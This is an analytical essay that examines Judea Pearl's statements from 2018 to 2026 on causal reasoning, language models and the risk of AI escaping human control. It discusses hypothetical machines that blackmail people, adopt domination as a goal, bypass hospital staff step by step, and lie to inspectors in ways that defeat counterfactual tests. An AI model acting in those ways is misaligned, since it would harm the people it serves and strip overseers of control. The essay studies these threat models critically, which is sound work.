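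An obvious precaution is to build the machine without curiosity. Pearl's answer is "so you lost", because people are curious and the machine would no longer emulate them. It would be like a monkey, which works for bananas but takes no interest in how they grow. The comparison somewhat understates monkeys' curiosity, since the psychologist Harry Harlow found around 1950 that rhesus monkeys would repeatedly solve mechanical puzzles with no food as a reward.

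Pearl's point also depends partly on how he defines general intelligence. He told The Peterman Post that it means acting "like you and me", with the autonomy people see in each other, and an incurious machine can't qualify by that definition. If strong AI only means general abilities at or above the human level, it is an open question whether a machine needs a baby's curiosity to have them. A company might leave out the curiosity and still have a valuable product.

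### From toys to people

The step from toys to people is the weakest in the argument, because "control" can mean two things. In one sense, a baby controls a toy once it knows what the toy will do when pressed. In Pearl's notation, it knows P(y | do(x)) for each action *x* it might take. In the other, the baby makes the toy produce an outcome it prefers, such as noise. The baby with the pacifier seems content with knowing, while the blackmailing robot also wants a particular outcome, and Pearl doesn't explain the difference.

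A robot whose only goal was knowledge could still be dangerous. To learn P(y | do(x)) about people, it might experiment on them without their consent. This danger is real and follows fairly directly from Pearl's premises, but it falls well short of a takeover.

Pearl treats modeling people as a simple extension of modeling anything else. Asked on the Causal Bandits Podcast whether a machine could learn what its user knows, he replied that the user is "just another environment". His answer seems right about modeling, but it doesn't address what the machine will do with the model.

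Human babies also complicate Pearl's argument. They have the restlessness he describes and soon learn that crying brings their parents, yet most don't grow up to blackmail people. Pearl can answer that children depend on other people for years and keep meeting others as strong as themselves, while a powerful machine might do neither. This is a good answer, but it means that the danger depends on the machine being much more powerful than the people around it, not just on its curiosity.

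### Trying domination out

Pearl described another route to the same result in an interview with his co-author, Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*. It starts from the idea that scientists usually improve a theory by changing one piece and testing the result, as Einstein did with Newton's physics, rather than by throwing the theory away. Pearl calls such a change a "local perturbation".

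He gave the Causal Bandits Podcast the example of malaria, which people once blamed on bad air from swamps. Someone who accepts the link between swamps and malaria can ask whether something people could act on lies between the two, such as mosquitoes or green grass. Mosquitoes are more likely because they can do things to people that grass can't. The explanation also affects what people pack, since they would bring a net for mosquitoes but a mask for bad air.

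Pearl told Mackenzie that no machine could yet revise a theory like this, but he could envision how one would, and he expected general AI to become smarter than scientists that way. He applied the same idea to how machines behave, saying that dominating the world could be one of these local perturbations and that the machine "might try it out, decide it's fun, and pursue it with vigor".

The malaria example doesn't quite apply to taking up domination as a goal, because replacing bad air with mosquitoes as the cause of malaria changes the machine's beliefs rather than its goals. The machine could use a net to test whether mosquitoes matter, but no experiment could show it that domination is fun unless it already had some way of scoring the result. The wish for control from the crib argument could provide that score, but then this argument would depend on the crib argument.

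Another answer is that the machine may be able to change its goals as freely as its theories, because its blueprint of itself includes them. If it judged each new goal by its present ones before trying it, it would probably reject domination, as a devoted father would refuse a pill that made him stop caring about his children. But it might try a new goal out of curiosity, as people sometimes go to a casino once and find that they like it, and by the time it judged that goal, it might no longer have the old goals to judge it by.

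Taking over the world would also be a large change, and a machine would more plausibly get there by many small steps. For example, a machine managing a hospital's supplies might find that orders arrive sooner when it doesn't wait for the pharmacist, and then try not waiting for the pharmacist's boss. Each step would look like an improvement on the one before. Pearl doesn't describe such a sequence, and people would have chances to notice it along the way, unless the machine worked out the steps in its causal model before trying them.

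### Chickens, dogs and Neanderthals

Pearl told Ford that people are "breeding a new species of intelligent animals". He said people will at first keep them as they keep chickens and dogs, but eventually the machines "will assume their own agency". In the best case, he added, people would have useful workers they could exploit, who would never demand legal rights or a minimum wage. In the crib argument, people are the pets instead of the machines.

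Chickens and dogs are odd examples to choose, since neither has shown any sign of escaping human control after thousands of years. Breeders have mostly wanted dogs that obey. Someone who bred only the cleverest puppies for generations might get a much less obedient animal. So the comparison supports Pearl only if the people building AI select for ability and neglect obedience, and he doesn't discuss whether they do.

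*Homo sapiens* is a better example for his purpose. "We extinguished all the other forms of human," he told Mackenzie, naming the Neanderthals and *Homo erectus*, and he asked what a machine ten million times smarter could do. But researchers still dispute how much our ancestors, climate and small population size each contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance, and the two groups interbred. The last known *Homo erectus* fossils, from Java, are more than 100,000 years old and probably predate our species' arrival there.

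Even if the history is right, it is only one case. Pearl told Fridman, "We have a sample of one," but added that a sample of one plus a theory is not "poverty of knowledge". His own work supports this, since the firing squad calculation combines the case of one dead prisoner with a causal model to reach an answer that the case alone couldn't give.

But the story stipulates how the firing squad works, whereas Pearl himself calls his theory about new species "conjectural". Other theories fit the Neanderthal case equally well. Perhaps the Neanderthals lost out because both species needed the same food and land. If so, a cleverer newcomer with different needs might have left them alone. Predicting what a machine would do requires knowing which of these causes mattered, and the extinction alone doesn't show that.

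### Why programmed responsibility might not hold

Pearl used to take comfort in comparing such machines to children. He told XL Semanal (2022), a Spanish magazine, that machines would tell right from wrong about as reliably as people do. Parents raise children hoping to pass on their values, he said, and although a son may turn out to be another Putin, they usually succeed.

A year later he told Mackenzie that he "used to feel safe about AI" and no longer did. Adults already accept some risk from teenagers who think faster than they do, but Pearl now imagined a machine a hundred million times faster than a person, with access to a hundred million times as much knowledge. It would do about three years of human thinking every second.

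The figure isn't an estimate, since elsewhere in the same interview Pearl calls the machines a million times more powerful than people and ten million times smarter. The argument only needs the gap to be large, because upbringing depends on correction and a parent who can't keep up can't provide it. This explains why people might fail to stop a bad change, but not why one would occur, since speed gives a machine no reason to go wrong. That explanation has to come from the crib and the local perturbations.

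In 2019 Pearl had noticed another problem with the comparison to children. He told Fridman that a robot would come to see its programmer as a child sees a parent, and would base its idea of God on that relationship. But a programmer, he said, disciplines the robot without giving it warmth. If children absorb their parents' values partly out of love for them, programming may be a poor substitute for raising a child, however fast it is.

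Mackenzie reminded Pearl that *The Book of Why* had discussed regret, and asked whether regret could still equip a machine to make ethical judgments. Pearl expected any general AI to include regret and responsibility, but he didn't know where that would lead. He said the new species might decide on its own to dominate the world, "no matter how well we program the guards of responsibility."

Pearl pointed to *Homo sapiens*, and then to local perturbations in which a machine tries domination and enjoys it. Regret wouldn't hold such a machine back, because regret requires a goal to determine which outcome is better. A machine that has come to enjoy power will regret a missed opportunity to take some, by the same calculation that makes a machine that wants to help a patient regret a missed diagnosis.

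The casino example also suggests that such machines could escape control, because the method the gambler uses to resist a bad urge could be used to resist a good one. A machine inclined to be honest can still calculate what it would gain by lying. Compassion is no more reliable as a safeguard, because the robot blackmailer succeeds by understanding what people fear.

This is a strong argument against relying on responsibility as one module among many, but a weaker one against controls outside the machine, such as limits on what it can access or a switch it can't reach. However, people have to operate those controls, and a robot like Pearl's could blackmail them.

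### "An effective architecture"

In January 2026, Harris asked Pearl how to build a system that would stay aligned with human interests while improving itself. Pearl didn't think anyone could imagine "an effective architecture" that would assure "alignment with our survival". He called Stuart Russell's proposal, a machine that remains uncertain about what people want, "a nice frame", but saw nothing to stop the new species from getting past it and playing. When Harris asked why some people doubt that a machine could form goals nobody anticipated, Pearl again brought up the baby in the crib.

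Pearl can't picture a design that guarantees safety, but he has no theorem proving that none exists, comparable to the one about the ladder of causation. When Harris asked about machines that improve themselves and escape human control, Pearl again relied on what he could not see: "I don't see any computational impediments to that horrifying dream." Someone else could say, with as much justification, that they see no theoretical impediment to a powerful machine that stays kind.

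Something isn't likely just because nothing prevents it. Nothing prevents every passenger on a crowded train from getting off at the same village station, but that is unlikely to happen. To show that machines are likely to escape human control, Pearl would have to estimate how many of the machines people might build would end up seeking control. He told Harris that nobody has the means to predict whether people could control such machines.

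That ignorance is still a reason for caution. An engineer who can't tell whether a bridge will stand doesn't open it to traffic, even if nobody has proved it will fall. If a dominating machine would be hard to remove once it existed, the people who want to build one should have to show that they can control it. Pearl's argument is quite strong when he uses it this way, and it doesn't depend on the Neanderthal example.

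Late in the Peterman Post interview, Pearl also wondered whether a robot might turn out to be a benevolent God, both just and almighty. The advantage, he said, would be that people would know exactly which sacrifice to make for which request. "Actually, what's wrong with it?" he asked. He said it was the first time he had thought about it.

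## Why Pearl says language models are not yet such machines

Pearl doesn't expect ChatGPT or its successors to behave like the robot in the crib. He dismissed deep learning, the method behind them, before ChatGPT existed, but his reason has changed twice since then. He first argued that a mathematical barrier separated existing systems from the machines he fears, while his latest reason doesn't involve such a barrier.

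### Curve fitting

In 2018 Pearl told Quanta Magazine that the achievements of deep learning "amount to just fitting a curve to data". A simple example of curve fitting is plotting a town's ice cream sales against the temperature and drawing the line that passes closest to the points. The line then gives the likely sales at temperatures that haven't come up before. A deep learning system does the same with millions of adjustable numbers, taking a photograph as input and giving "cat" or "tiger" as output.

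Pearl said he was very impressed that curve fitting had solved so many problems, because nobody had expected it to. But he complained that the result stays at the level of association, however skillfully anyone handles the data. He called it "a mathematical fact, not opinion" that associations aren't enough to answer questions about interventions.

That fact concerns the data rather than the curve, though. If researchers give patients randomly chosen doses of a drug and fit a curve to the survival rates, the curve shows what would happen if a doctor gave a particular dose. Labeled photographs are passive observations, so Pearl was right about most deep learning in 2018. But game-playing programs were already learning from the results of their own moves.

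In *What Is Causal Inference*, slides for a seminar at UCLA, Pearl (2022) contrasted a paradigm in which researchers ask how best to fit the data with a scientific one in which they ask what the world must be like before they can answer a question. He also listed automated scientists as a future direction.

The 2018 version of Pearl's argument, from *The Book of Why*, still circulates. In November 2026, *QOTD* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), a quote-of-the-day article for TechRadar, featured the book's line that deep learning has produced machines with "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence". Pearl had already changed part of his argument by then.

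### The firing squad answer

In September 2023 Mackenzie asked Pearl whether AI programs were still at the lowest level of the ladder. Pearl said this had changed. ChatGPT had made him "reconsider" his proof that a program can't answer causal questions from observations alone. He had been thinking of programs that learn from data such as records of who fired and who died. ChatGPT learned from text, where people have already written things like "smoking causes cancer" and "he would have died anyway". Pearl said the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore" because text can contain information from the two higher levels.

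Pearl asked ChatGPT what would have happened to the dead prisoner if the first rifleman had not fired. It began with side issues, such as the danger of shooting people. After more prompting, it answered that the second rifleman could still have killed the prisoner, assuming he had received the signal and acted on it. Given that both men always fire on the signal and that one shot is enough, it then concluded that the prisoner would still be dead. It correctly called this a case of overdetermination, in which an effect has more than one sufficient cause. Pearl gave that answer an A+.

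The second answer deserves more credit than Pearl gave it, because "could" is the right word until someone specifies that the second rifleman always obeys. The A+ answer is less impressive, because the firing squad had been in Pearl's books since 2000 and ChatGPT may well have learned the answer along with the question. A small change to the story would make a better test. If the first rifleman is nervous, the probabilities used earlier give the prisoner a 6.25% chance of being alive, and a program can't get that number by repeating a memorized answer that he dies.

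In the LessWrong post *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, rotatingpaguro (2023) welcomed Pearl's remark about reconsidering his proof. But the causal hierarchy theorem still holds, because a library of doctors' conclusions isn't lower-level information. Pearl was more accurate in a later interview with The Peterman Post, where he said that language models "do not violate the restriction of the ladder".

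Pearl also warned Mackenzie that ChatGPT "doesn't have a causal model itself", meaning that it has no structure into which it can fit new knowledge. His example was a problem about inoculations with the same causal structure as the firing squad. Suppose a health office orders vaccinations, a nurse passes on the order, and two clinics each give a child a dose that would be enough alone. Someone with a causal model of the firing squad only has to rename the variables to see that the child would have been protected without the first clinic. Pearl said ChatGPT would need prompting again from scratch. Anyone can test this by changing the story and keeping the structure, but Pearl didn't tell Mackenzie whether he had tried it.

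### One and three-fourths

Pearl gave a higher rating, "level one and three-fourths", to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. A program that plays many games of chess can learn which moves lead to checkmate more often, and it learns this by making the moves, which are interventions.

Pearl gave two reasons for withholding the last quarter. The program can't infer anything about a third move it has never tried, and it can't predict the effect of doing A and B together from having done each separately. For example, suppose a hallway light is off and pressing either of two switches turns it on. If the switches are wired in parallel, pressing both will also turn it on. If they are wired like the switches at the top and bottom of a staircase, where each reverses the other, pressing both will leave it off. Trying the switches one at a time won't reveal how they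 are wired, which a wiring diagram would show.

Chess is an awkward example for Pearl, because a program that has the rules can compute exactly what any move does to the board, including moves it has never tried. The rules are in effect a causal model of the board, and AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, used them to look ahead. This supports Pearl's view that a causal model supplies what trial and error lacks, but it also means that a reinforcement learning system can have such a model.

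### Summaries of other people's models

Pearl had a new description of language models by January 2026, when he said on Making Sense that they summarize "world models" written by people, instead of discovering those models directly from data. A world model is an account of how some part of the world works. For example, doctors observe patients, decide what a treatment does and write an article, and the language model learns from the article. Pearl considers it a mystery how language models do this summarizing.

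He made the same argument at greater length to The Peterman Post. The interview is undated but is most likely from July 2026. *The Peterman Pod* lists no episode with Pearl from mid-March to early May, and the interview was online by late July.

Stomach ulcers show why it matters whether a machine summarizes or discovers. In 1980 most doctors blamed ulcers on stress and acid, and a language model trained on everything written by then would probably have given the same explanation. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found bacteria in samples from patients' stomachs, and in 1984 Marshall drank a culture of them and his stomach became inflamed. This intervention produced evidence that wasn't in any article.

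But relying on human judgment isn't a fault by Pearl's own standards. His method needs a causal diagram, and he told The Peterman Post that the diagram can come from judgment if it is meaningful and someone is willing to defend it. Nobody needs an experiment to know that a rooster's crow doesn't make the sun rise. When the interviewer asked what happens if the intuition is wrong, Pearl admitted this was a problem and said language models have it too. They average a huge number of judgments they have no control over, including some from people trying to make the system fail.

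Pearl's method has the advantage of making assumptions easier to check. An analyst's diagram may have only a dozen arrows, and a critic can dispute them one at a time, which nobody can do with the judgments inside a language model. But a language model may still have assumptions good enough to reason with, even if people can't check them this way.

On Making Sense, Harris asked whether companies could also feed in the hospital data. Pearl replied that nobody can get causation from correlation, and he had already said that more data and computing power wouldn't be enough. He is right if the extra data is of the same kind. But hospitals also run randomized trials, and adding the results could help a great deal.

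Pearl also explained why his slogan "Faking it is having it" doesn't apply to language models. He told The Peterman Post that he had said it because correct answers to causal questions are so hard to fake. A faker who stored the answers would need an impossibly large memory. With thirty yes-or-no variables, for example, an experimenter can leave each one alone, set it to yes, or set it to no, which gives 3³⁰ possible experiments, or about 206 trillion, not counting counterfactual questions. Pearl said that language models avoid this problem because they "steal from the Internet".

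However, the Internet doesn't contain 206 trillion answers about one system either. Stealing explains a correct answer only if someone has already written that answer or a similar one. If a language model reliably answered questions about a device someone had just invented, Pearl's own argument would suggest that it was deriving the answers from something compact, like a causal model. It might have learned to do this from Pearl's books, but his students learn from them too.

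### A test without articles

Pearl proposes testing a machine by giving it raw data. "Look at patients, look at cancer, look at smoking," he told The Peterman Post. He would also give it some experiments to run and ask it to be an automated scientist. He thinks today's language models can't do this without access to articles on the Internet.

No one could tell from the raw data alone whether smoking causes cancer. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might make people both inclined to smoke and prone to cancer, and records of smokers and cancer patients can't rule that out without further assumptions. Pearl accepts this, and says that a language model trying to explain raw data would be "in the same difficulty as you are".

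The experiments make the test informative. A machine would have to think of the gene, then find an experiment that could distinguish between the two explanations. It might choose half of a large group of smokers at random, help them to quit, and compare the two halves' cancer rates years later. If the gene were the whole explanation, quitting would make no difference. The theorem doesn't predict that a language model will fail this test, because the experiment supplies the missing information, so the test measures how well the machine thinks of explanations and chooses between them.

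"Without access to the Internet articles" could mean two things. If it means that the machine can't look anything up during the test, the machine can still use what it learned from articles in training. If it means that the machine can't be trained on articles or other human writing, no language model can take the test, because it would have no language. Pearl told Mackenzie that a system trained only on data from actual firing squads "could not even understand the question".

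No human scientist would pass the stricter version either. The researchers who discovered that smoking causes cancer had read a great deal. Pearl can point to babies, who learn about their toys without the Internet, but babies don't make scientific discoveries. Pearl thinks people are born with a causal model or template that they update throughout life, so even a baby starts with more than raw data.

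A fairer test would be to give the machine what scientists had read and ask it to find something they didn't yet know. For example, researchers could train a language model only on text from before 1980, then give it samples from ulcer patients and access to a laboratory. If it identified bacteria as a cause of ulcers, it couldn't have done so just by summarizing what doctors had written.

### What Pearl would add

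Pearl told The Peterman Post that he would combine what language models do well with a calculus of interventions and a calculus of counterfactuals. He thinks they are good at inferring the properties of a whole population from a limited sample, which is a hard problem even at the lowest level of the ladder. When Harris asked on Making Sense whether deep learning was a dead end, Pearl answered, "No, it's a step," though he agreed that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

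In the example of the drug that helped only patients with natural resistance, the calculus would take a question (what would happen if everyone took the drug?) and an assumption (doctors go by one symptom), and produce the formula for averaging the survival rates of patients with and without the symptom. Someone would still have to estimate those rates from a limited number of patients.

With one symptom, anyone can estimate survival rates by counting patients. With thirty yes-or-no symptoms, there are more than a billion possible groups, nearly all of them empty. Estimating survival rates for those groups means generalizing from similar patients, which deep learning does well. The calculus of counterfactuals would then deal with questions about one patient, such as whether a woman who died after taking the drug would have lived without it.

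Pearl, a little oddly, makes the language model the statistician in this partnership. By his own account, it has mostly absorbed people's opinions about causes, which are just what someone needs to draw a causal diagram. A language model could propose a diagram from the medical literature and pass it to one of the free programs that already carry out parts of Pearl's calculus. The combined system would depend on the literature, so it wouldn't pass his test. But it could answer many questions about interventions, and engineers could build it largely from existing parts.

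### Can both claims be true?

Pearl told The Peterman Post that he saw no impediment to his combination reaching AGI, "with the danger that it presents to us". He warns that a machine might escape human control if it can discover causes for itself and wants control over its surroundings, but he thinks that today's language models are not such machines.

Pearl's view implies that the limitations of language models protect people from the machines he fears most, but only as long as these models really are the wrong approach to general AI. He told Mackenzie that ChatGPT had slowed progress towards general AI by drawing resources away from the right approach. When Mackenzie suggested that this might be a good thing, Pearl said he was torn. "Maybe it's a blessing that ChatGPT is so stupid," he said. Language models could still be dangerous in ways that don't require causal understanding.

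In 2018 the ladder of causation seemed to guarantee that a machine learning only from observations couldn't have a good causal model. Pearl has since accepted that text and experiments can both supply what observations lack, and language models can have both. After the models learn to predict text, developers usually train them further by trial and reward, and a model that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again is experimenting in a small way. The theorem doesn't imply that such a system has a good causal model, but it no longer gives a reason to rule one out.

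An interviewer for the Peterman Post asked Pearl whether a fleet of robots could supply some of what language models lack by doing experiments without much direction, feeding the results into a shared language model and repeating this until they discovered things. "Sure, but I need to know how we do," Pearl said. He pointed out that monkeys never arrived at Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. He thinks the curiosity that monkeys lack is necessary for such discoveries but may not be sufficient.

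Pearl's "Sure" answered a question about only part of the problem, so it isn't a retraction. He could reasonably reply that random experiments are a very slow way to learn, as the 206 trillion possible experiments on thirty variables suggest. A machine with a causal model can choose the few experiments that would distinguish between its best theories, so the robots might need such a model before they could make progress. But this argument is about how long discovery would take, and faster robots or better guesses from the language model would weaken it.

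If curiosity is what language models lack, its absence offers even less protection, because developers could add it deliberately, as the builders do in the crib scenario.

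## How much risk Pearl sees, and how his statements changed from 2018 to 2026

Pearl has given very different impressions of how worried he is about machines that discover causes for themselves. In *The Book of Why* (2018), he saw no reason to refrain from building machines that know good from evil better than people do, but that same year he told Ford that people have to worry about AI. He doesn't estimate how likely people are to lose control of such machines or when anyone might build them.

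### The moral robot

In the book's last chapter, *Big Data, Artificial Intelligence, and the Big Questions*, Pearl asks whether strong AI is a Pandora's box and breaks the question into five parts. He answers that people have not yet made machines that think, but that they can, will and should make them, and that they can make machines that tell good from evil.

For Pearl, whether we should build such machines depends on whether they can be moral. He thinks a moral machine must first be able to reflect on its own actions, which requires counterfactual reasoning. Adding another agent to the same computation then produces empathy and fairness. He rejects fixed rules like those of the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose robots must never injure a human being, because such rules lead to contradictions. He thinks builders should instead give machines human mental abilities, such as foresight,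 self-restraint and empathy, and let the machines make their own decisions.

People would correct such a robot by talking to it. In Pearl's example, a house robot vacuums upstairs while its owner is asleep, and the owner says, "You shouldn't have woken me up." The robot has to work out that the noise was the problem, so it may still vacuum upstairs when the owner is out, but shouldn't vacuum downstairs if that would wake him. Once a robot can learn morals this way, Pearl wrote, many apocalyptic visions "start to recede into irrelevance".

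But a robot that can tell good from evil may not prefer good. Pearl recognized this in his interview with Quanta Magazine, published the same month as the book, where his evil robot has components that maintain society's norms but consistently ignores them. The book's moral robot would presumably have similar components, and Pearl doesn't explain why it would follow them. Self-restraint doesn't guarantee good behavior either, since it can serve bad aims, as when a burglar waits for a family to leave.

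### From "I'm concerned" to "Absolutely"

Ford recorded the interviews for his book between February and August 2018, so Pearl's warning about a new species came within months of his hopeful chapter. In 2019 Pearl endorsed Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which defines the problem of control as "retaining absolute power over machines that are more powerful than us". Pearl wrote that the book "made me a convert" to Russell's concerns.

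It is odd that Pearl wrote this a year after warning Ford. Part of the explanation may be that he went on to contrast Russell, a leading authority on AI, with "outside alarmists and futurists". The worried people he had named in *The Book of Why*, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, were not AI researchers. Publishers print endorsements to sell books, so this one is limited evidence of his views. It also covers only Russell's concerns, and Pearl later doubted Russell's solution.

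| Date | Source | What Pearl said |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | *The Book of Why* | A moral robot would make many apocalyptic fears irrelevant |
| 2018 | Ford's interview for Packt | People are breeding a new species and must be "very cautious" |
| 2019 | Endorsement of *Human Compatible* | He is now "a convert" to Russell's concerns about control |
| 2019 | Lex Fridman Podcast | "I'm concerned", because the new species could take over the world |
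| April 2022 | XL Semanal | AI is simply new, and could prove either frightening or very convenient |
| September 2023 | Mackenzie | "I used to feel safe about AI" |
| January 2026 | Making Sense | "Absolutely" takes seriously the fear that AI will get away from people |
| 2026, probably July | The Peterman Post | A curious robot might blackmail people, but a benevolent robot god might be good |

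Pearl's worry didn't rise steadily. His remark that he used to feel safe fits what he had told XL Semanal the year before, but not what he had told Ford or Fridman. He did lose confidence that a good upbringing would be enough. In 2022 he took comfort in comparing a moral machine to a child, but in 2023 the comparison no longer reassured him.

He was right to drop it, for a reason he didn't give. If upbringing works 99 times in 100, the chance that all of a hundred children turn out well is only about 37%. An upbringing that usually works is good enough for children only because no child can overpower everybody else, so the others can usually restrain one who turns out badly. If a single bad machine could overpower everybody else, the same success rate across a hundred separately trained machines would mean about a 63% chance of disaster.

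Pearl's own reason was the machine's far greater speed and knowledge. ChatGPT had appeared between the two interviews, but he didn't attribute his change of mind to it, and he thinks it has delayed the dangerous kind of machine. He could have made the argument about speed in 2018, when computers were already far faster than people at most tasks computers could do.

Pearl also remained hopeful. The robot god he imagined for The Peterman Post, "both just and almighty", is close to the moral robot of 2018, which he hoped would teach people a clearer sense of justice. Unlike that robot, the god is almighty, so people would have no remedy if it turned out not to be just.

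Pearl's "Absolutely" of January 2026, the strongest-sounding statement in the table, answered Harris's question about whether he took seriously, in principle, the old fear that an AGI could keep improving itself and get away from us. When Harris asked again about a system that would take over, Pearl's reply in the transcript was "Yes, definitely for sure. That's possible." He was certain only that a takeover is possible, not that it is likely.

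### Why he won't give a number

Harris complained to Pearl that people running the major AI companies put the chance of disaster at around 20% and were still going as fast as possible. Pearl answered that anyone who says 20% or 5% is just talking, because nobody has a "technical instrument" for predicting whether people can control such a machine.

Harris compared the companies with the Manhattan Project physicists, who had asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The comparison supports Pearl's position more than Harris's. The physicists could calculate that the fireball would lose more energy as radiation than fusing nitrogen would release, but nobody has similar equations for a machine with its own goals.

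Yet Pearl doesn't normally think that a probability needs an instrument. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that it is "a degree of uncertainty that an agent has about the world". A woman about to marry has no model of how marriages end, but she can say whether she thinks her marriage is more likely to last than a coin is to land heads. Pearl told Ford he had "no doubt" that strong AI was feasible, and his only reason was that he hadn't seen any theoretical impediment.

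The best defense of his refusal comes from his own field. In the hospital records from the causal hierarchy theorem, half the patients got a treatment, and half of each group recovered. Treated patients who recovered make up a quarter of the total, and anywhere from none to all of the untreated half might have recovered with the treatment. So if everybody got it, between 25% and 75% would recover, and choosing 50% requires an added assumption. A million more records of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range.

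Two people who put the risk from AI at 5% and 20% may agree on all the evidence and differ only in assumptions neither has stated. By contrast, anyone can check a weather forecaster's 20% by seeing whether it rains on about a fifth of the days with that forecast.

In an October 2026 interview by Alpañés (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, Hinton does put the chance that AI "will destroy us" at 1%, but Pearl refused to answer a slightly different question. In one of Pearl's scenarios, the machines keep people as pets, so people lose control without being destroyed. Someone could consistently think this much more likely than extinction.

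Pearl can also recommend caution without estimating the risk. Suppose losing control would do a thousand times as much harm as taking some precaution, and the precaution would prevent it. Then the precaution is worth taking if the probability of losing control is above 0.1%. Pearl doesn't have to choose between 5% and 20% to conclude that, and he told Harris it was "quite feasible" that a machine would come to want to play around with people. But the argument works only for precautions that do little harm by comparison. Whether to give up strong AI altogether, and the cures it might find, could depend on whether the risk is 1% or 20%, and Pearl's refusal to give a number leaves people without an answer to that question.

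Pearl is just as reluctant to give dates. When Fridman asked how far away human-level machines were, Pearl said he wasn't a futurist. Mackenzie asked what people would see in the next one to five years, and Pearl talked about what he would like to see. He came closest to a forecast in 2018, when he told Quanta Magazine that people would program models of reality into machines in "maybe 10 years". He gave no date for the second step, in which machines propose and test such models themselves.

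Pearl told The Peterman Post that researchers in 1965 would probably have expected human-level machine intelligence within twenty years, but that by 1985 they had made no progress. This is a good reason to distrust predicted dates for its arrival, including distant ones.

### Misuse now, loss of control later

When Mackenzie asked what ethical guidelines he would recommend, Pearl described two dangers. He said ChatGPT was already dangerous because dictators or greedy businesses could use it to combine and distort data and so control part of the population. The other danger would come with general AI. He said "we don't even have the metaphors" to understand how dangerous general AI is or what people would need to control it.

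This is a serious complaint coming from Pearl, who told Fridman that all our intelligence is built around metaphors, which connect something unfamiliar to something familiar. He has compared these machines to dogs, teenagers, the conquerors of the Neanderthals, a baby and a god. Dogs obey and most teenagers turn out well, but the Neanderthals are extinct, so the comparisons lead to different predictions.

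The two dangers call for different remedies. Keeping the technology away from people who want to do harm would help prevent misuse, but it would not stop a machine from acquiring harmful goals of its own, which could happen even if its owner were careful and well-meaning. Some measures, such as limits on collecting private data, would help with both dangers, because the robot blackmailer in Pearl's crib scenario relies on having a lot of private data about its victim, as a dictator would.

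The first danger could also lead to the second. A dictator who wanted to control a population would have good reason to build a machine that was good at controlling people, and the machine might then control the dictator too. Pearl doesn't discuss this possibility.

### What a committee could do

Pearl is more willing to regulate today's systems than the future ones he fears. He told Mackenzie that some regulation was needed to keep the technology from people who would misuse it. When he discussed giving general AI human-compatible ethics in time, he said people could form a committee, "but I don't know what that committee will do". He had been just as doubtful in 2018, when he told Ford, "I don't know how to be cautious without suppressing science," and declined to debate how to regulate research.

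In *The Book of Why*, Pearl discusses a 1975 conference at Asilomar, in California, where biologists agreed on safety practices for moving genes between organisms. He says the agreement held up well for four decades. A 2017 conference of the same name produced 23 principles for AI. Under one of them, highly autonomous systems should be designed so that people can be sure their goals and behavior will match human values. Pearl found this vague, but thought it could be made definite by requiring that such systems be able to declare their intentions and discuss causes and effects with people.

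A committee could start there. A machine might lie about its intentions, but inspectors could sometimes check whether it had. Suppose a hospital robot moves a trolley of drugs away from a nurse and says it was clearing the corridor. The inspectors could clear the corridor themselves and see whether the robot still moves the trolley. This is a counterfactual test of the kind Pearl made precise. However, a machine clever enough to recognize the test could pass it and go on lying.

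The biologists at Asilomar could also reduce the risk by working with weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. Nobody knows how to make a similarly safe version of a machine whose whole value lies in being more capable than people.

Other researchers have asked for more than Pearl has. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with 31,810 signatures, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. On Pearl's view, such a pause might not have delayed the new species, because it could have moved money and people from language models back to the approach he thinks is right.

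The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) calls only for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Russell and Horvitz are among the first fifty names on it. Pearl is not, but many more people signed, so his absence from the first fifty doesn't show that he declined to sign.

A 2025 Future of Life Institute statement with 134,015 signatures goes furthest, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. If Pearl is right that nobody knows how to control such a machine, that consensus cannot exist yet. But he did not propose a ban when he discussed regulation with Ford or Mackenzie.

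### Why he keeps working on it

Pearl told Making Sense that the danger wouldn't stop him from trying to understand AI, "simply because I want to understand myself". He said he was working towards a dominating species only indirectly, and that his aim was to learn what intelligence in general can do. He told The Peterman Post that he was "an egotistic organism" who wanted to understand himself.

Other people can use his results regardless of his motive. He and his students developed and published much of the mathematics that he thinks language models lack. If he is right about what is missing, his research has done more than most people's to bring the danger closer.

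Pearl could give a better reason than curiosity for working on strong AI. He complains in *The Book of Why* that when a deep learning system fails, its programmer has no idea how to fix it, and he has always preferred systems whose behavior people can prove things about. If somebody is going to build strong AI anyway, a design with an explicit causal model might be easier to inspect and repair, so the danger would be a reason to work on it. But people may still be unable to stop a machine they understand.

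Pearl told Mackenzie that he would like to see research shift from machine learning to general AI, but he was also torn over whether ChatGPT's limits were a blessing, because they might delay the new species. He would have no reason to welcome a delay if he thought the risk of disaster was negligible. He presumably doesn't think disaster is nearly certain either, since he wants the shift, unless he values understanding the mind enough to accept almost any risk.

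## Three views that part from Pearl's

Geoffrey Hinton thinks the present approach to AI is working. If he is right, the limits of language models won't delay Pearl's new species. Yann LeCun agrees with Pearl that language models won't lead to human-level AI, but he doesn't expect intelligent machines to want power. Stuart Russell thinks a machine could be dangerous without curiosity or free will, and has proposed a way to keep it under control.

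### Hinton: the machines already understand

On Making Sense, Harris asked Pearl whether Hinton or other pioneers disagreed with him. Pearl said he didn't think they did, but that they didn't address causation. He recalled Hinton saying that the field faced something like a deadlock (the transcript is garbled here) and that "this is not the way to get AGI".

Hinton himself said nearly the opposite in 2025 and 2026. In *AI* (2025), an October episode of The Weekly Show with Jon Stewart, he said that a language model understands a question "in pretty much the same way people do". According to Fortune (2026), he argued in June 2026 that language models are on the same path as AlphaGo, which first copied expert Go players and then overtook them by generating its own training data. Pearl may have been thinking of Hinton's 2017 comments to Axios that he was deeply suspicious of the standard method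 for training neural networks and that researchers might have to start again, or he may have confused Hinton with LeCun.

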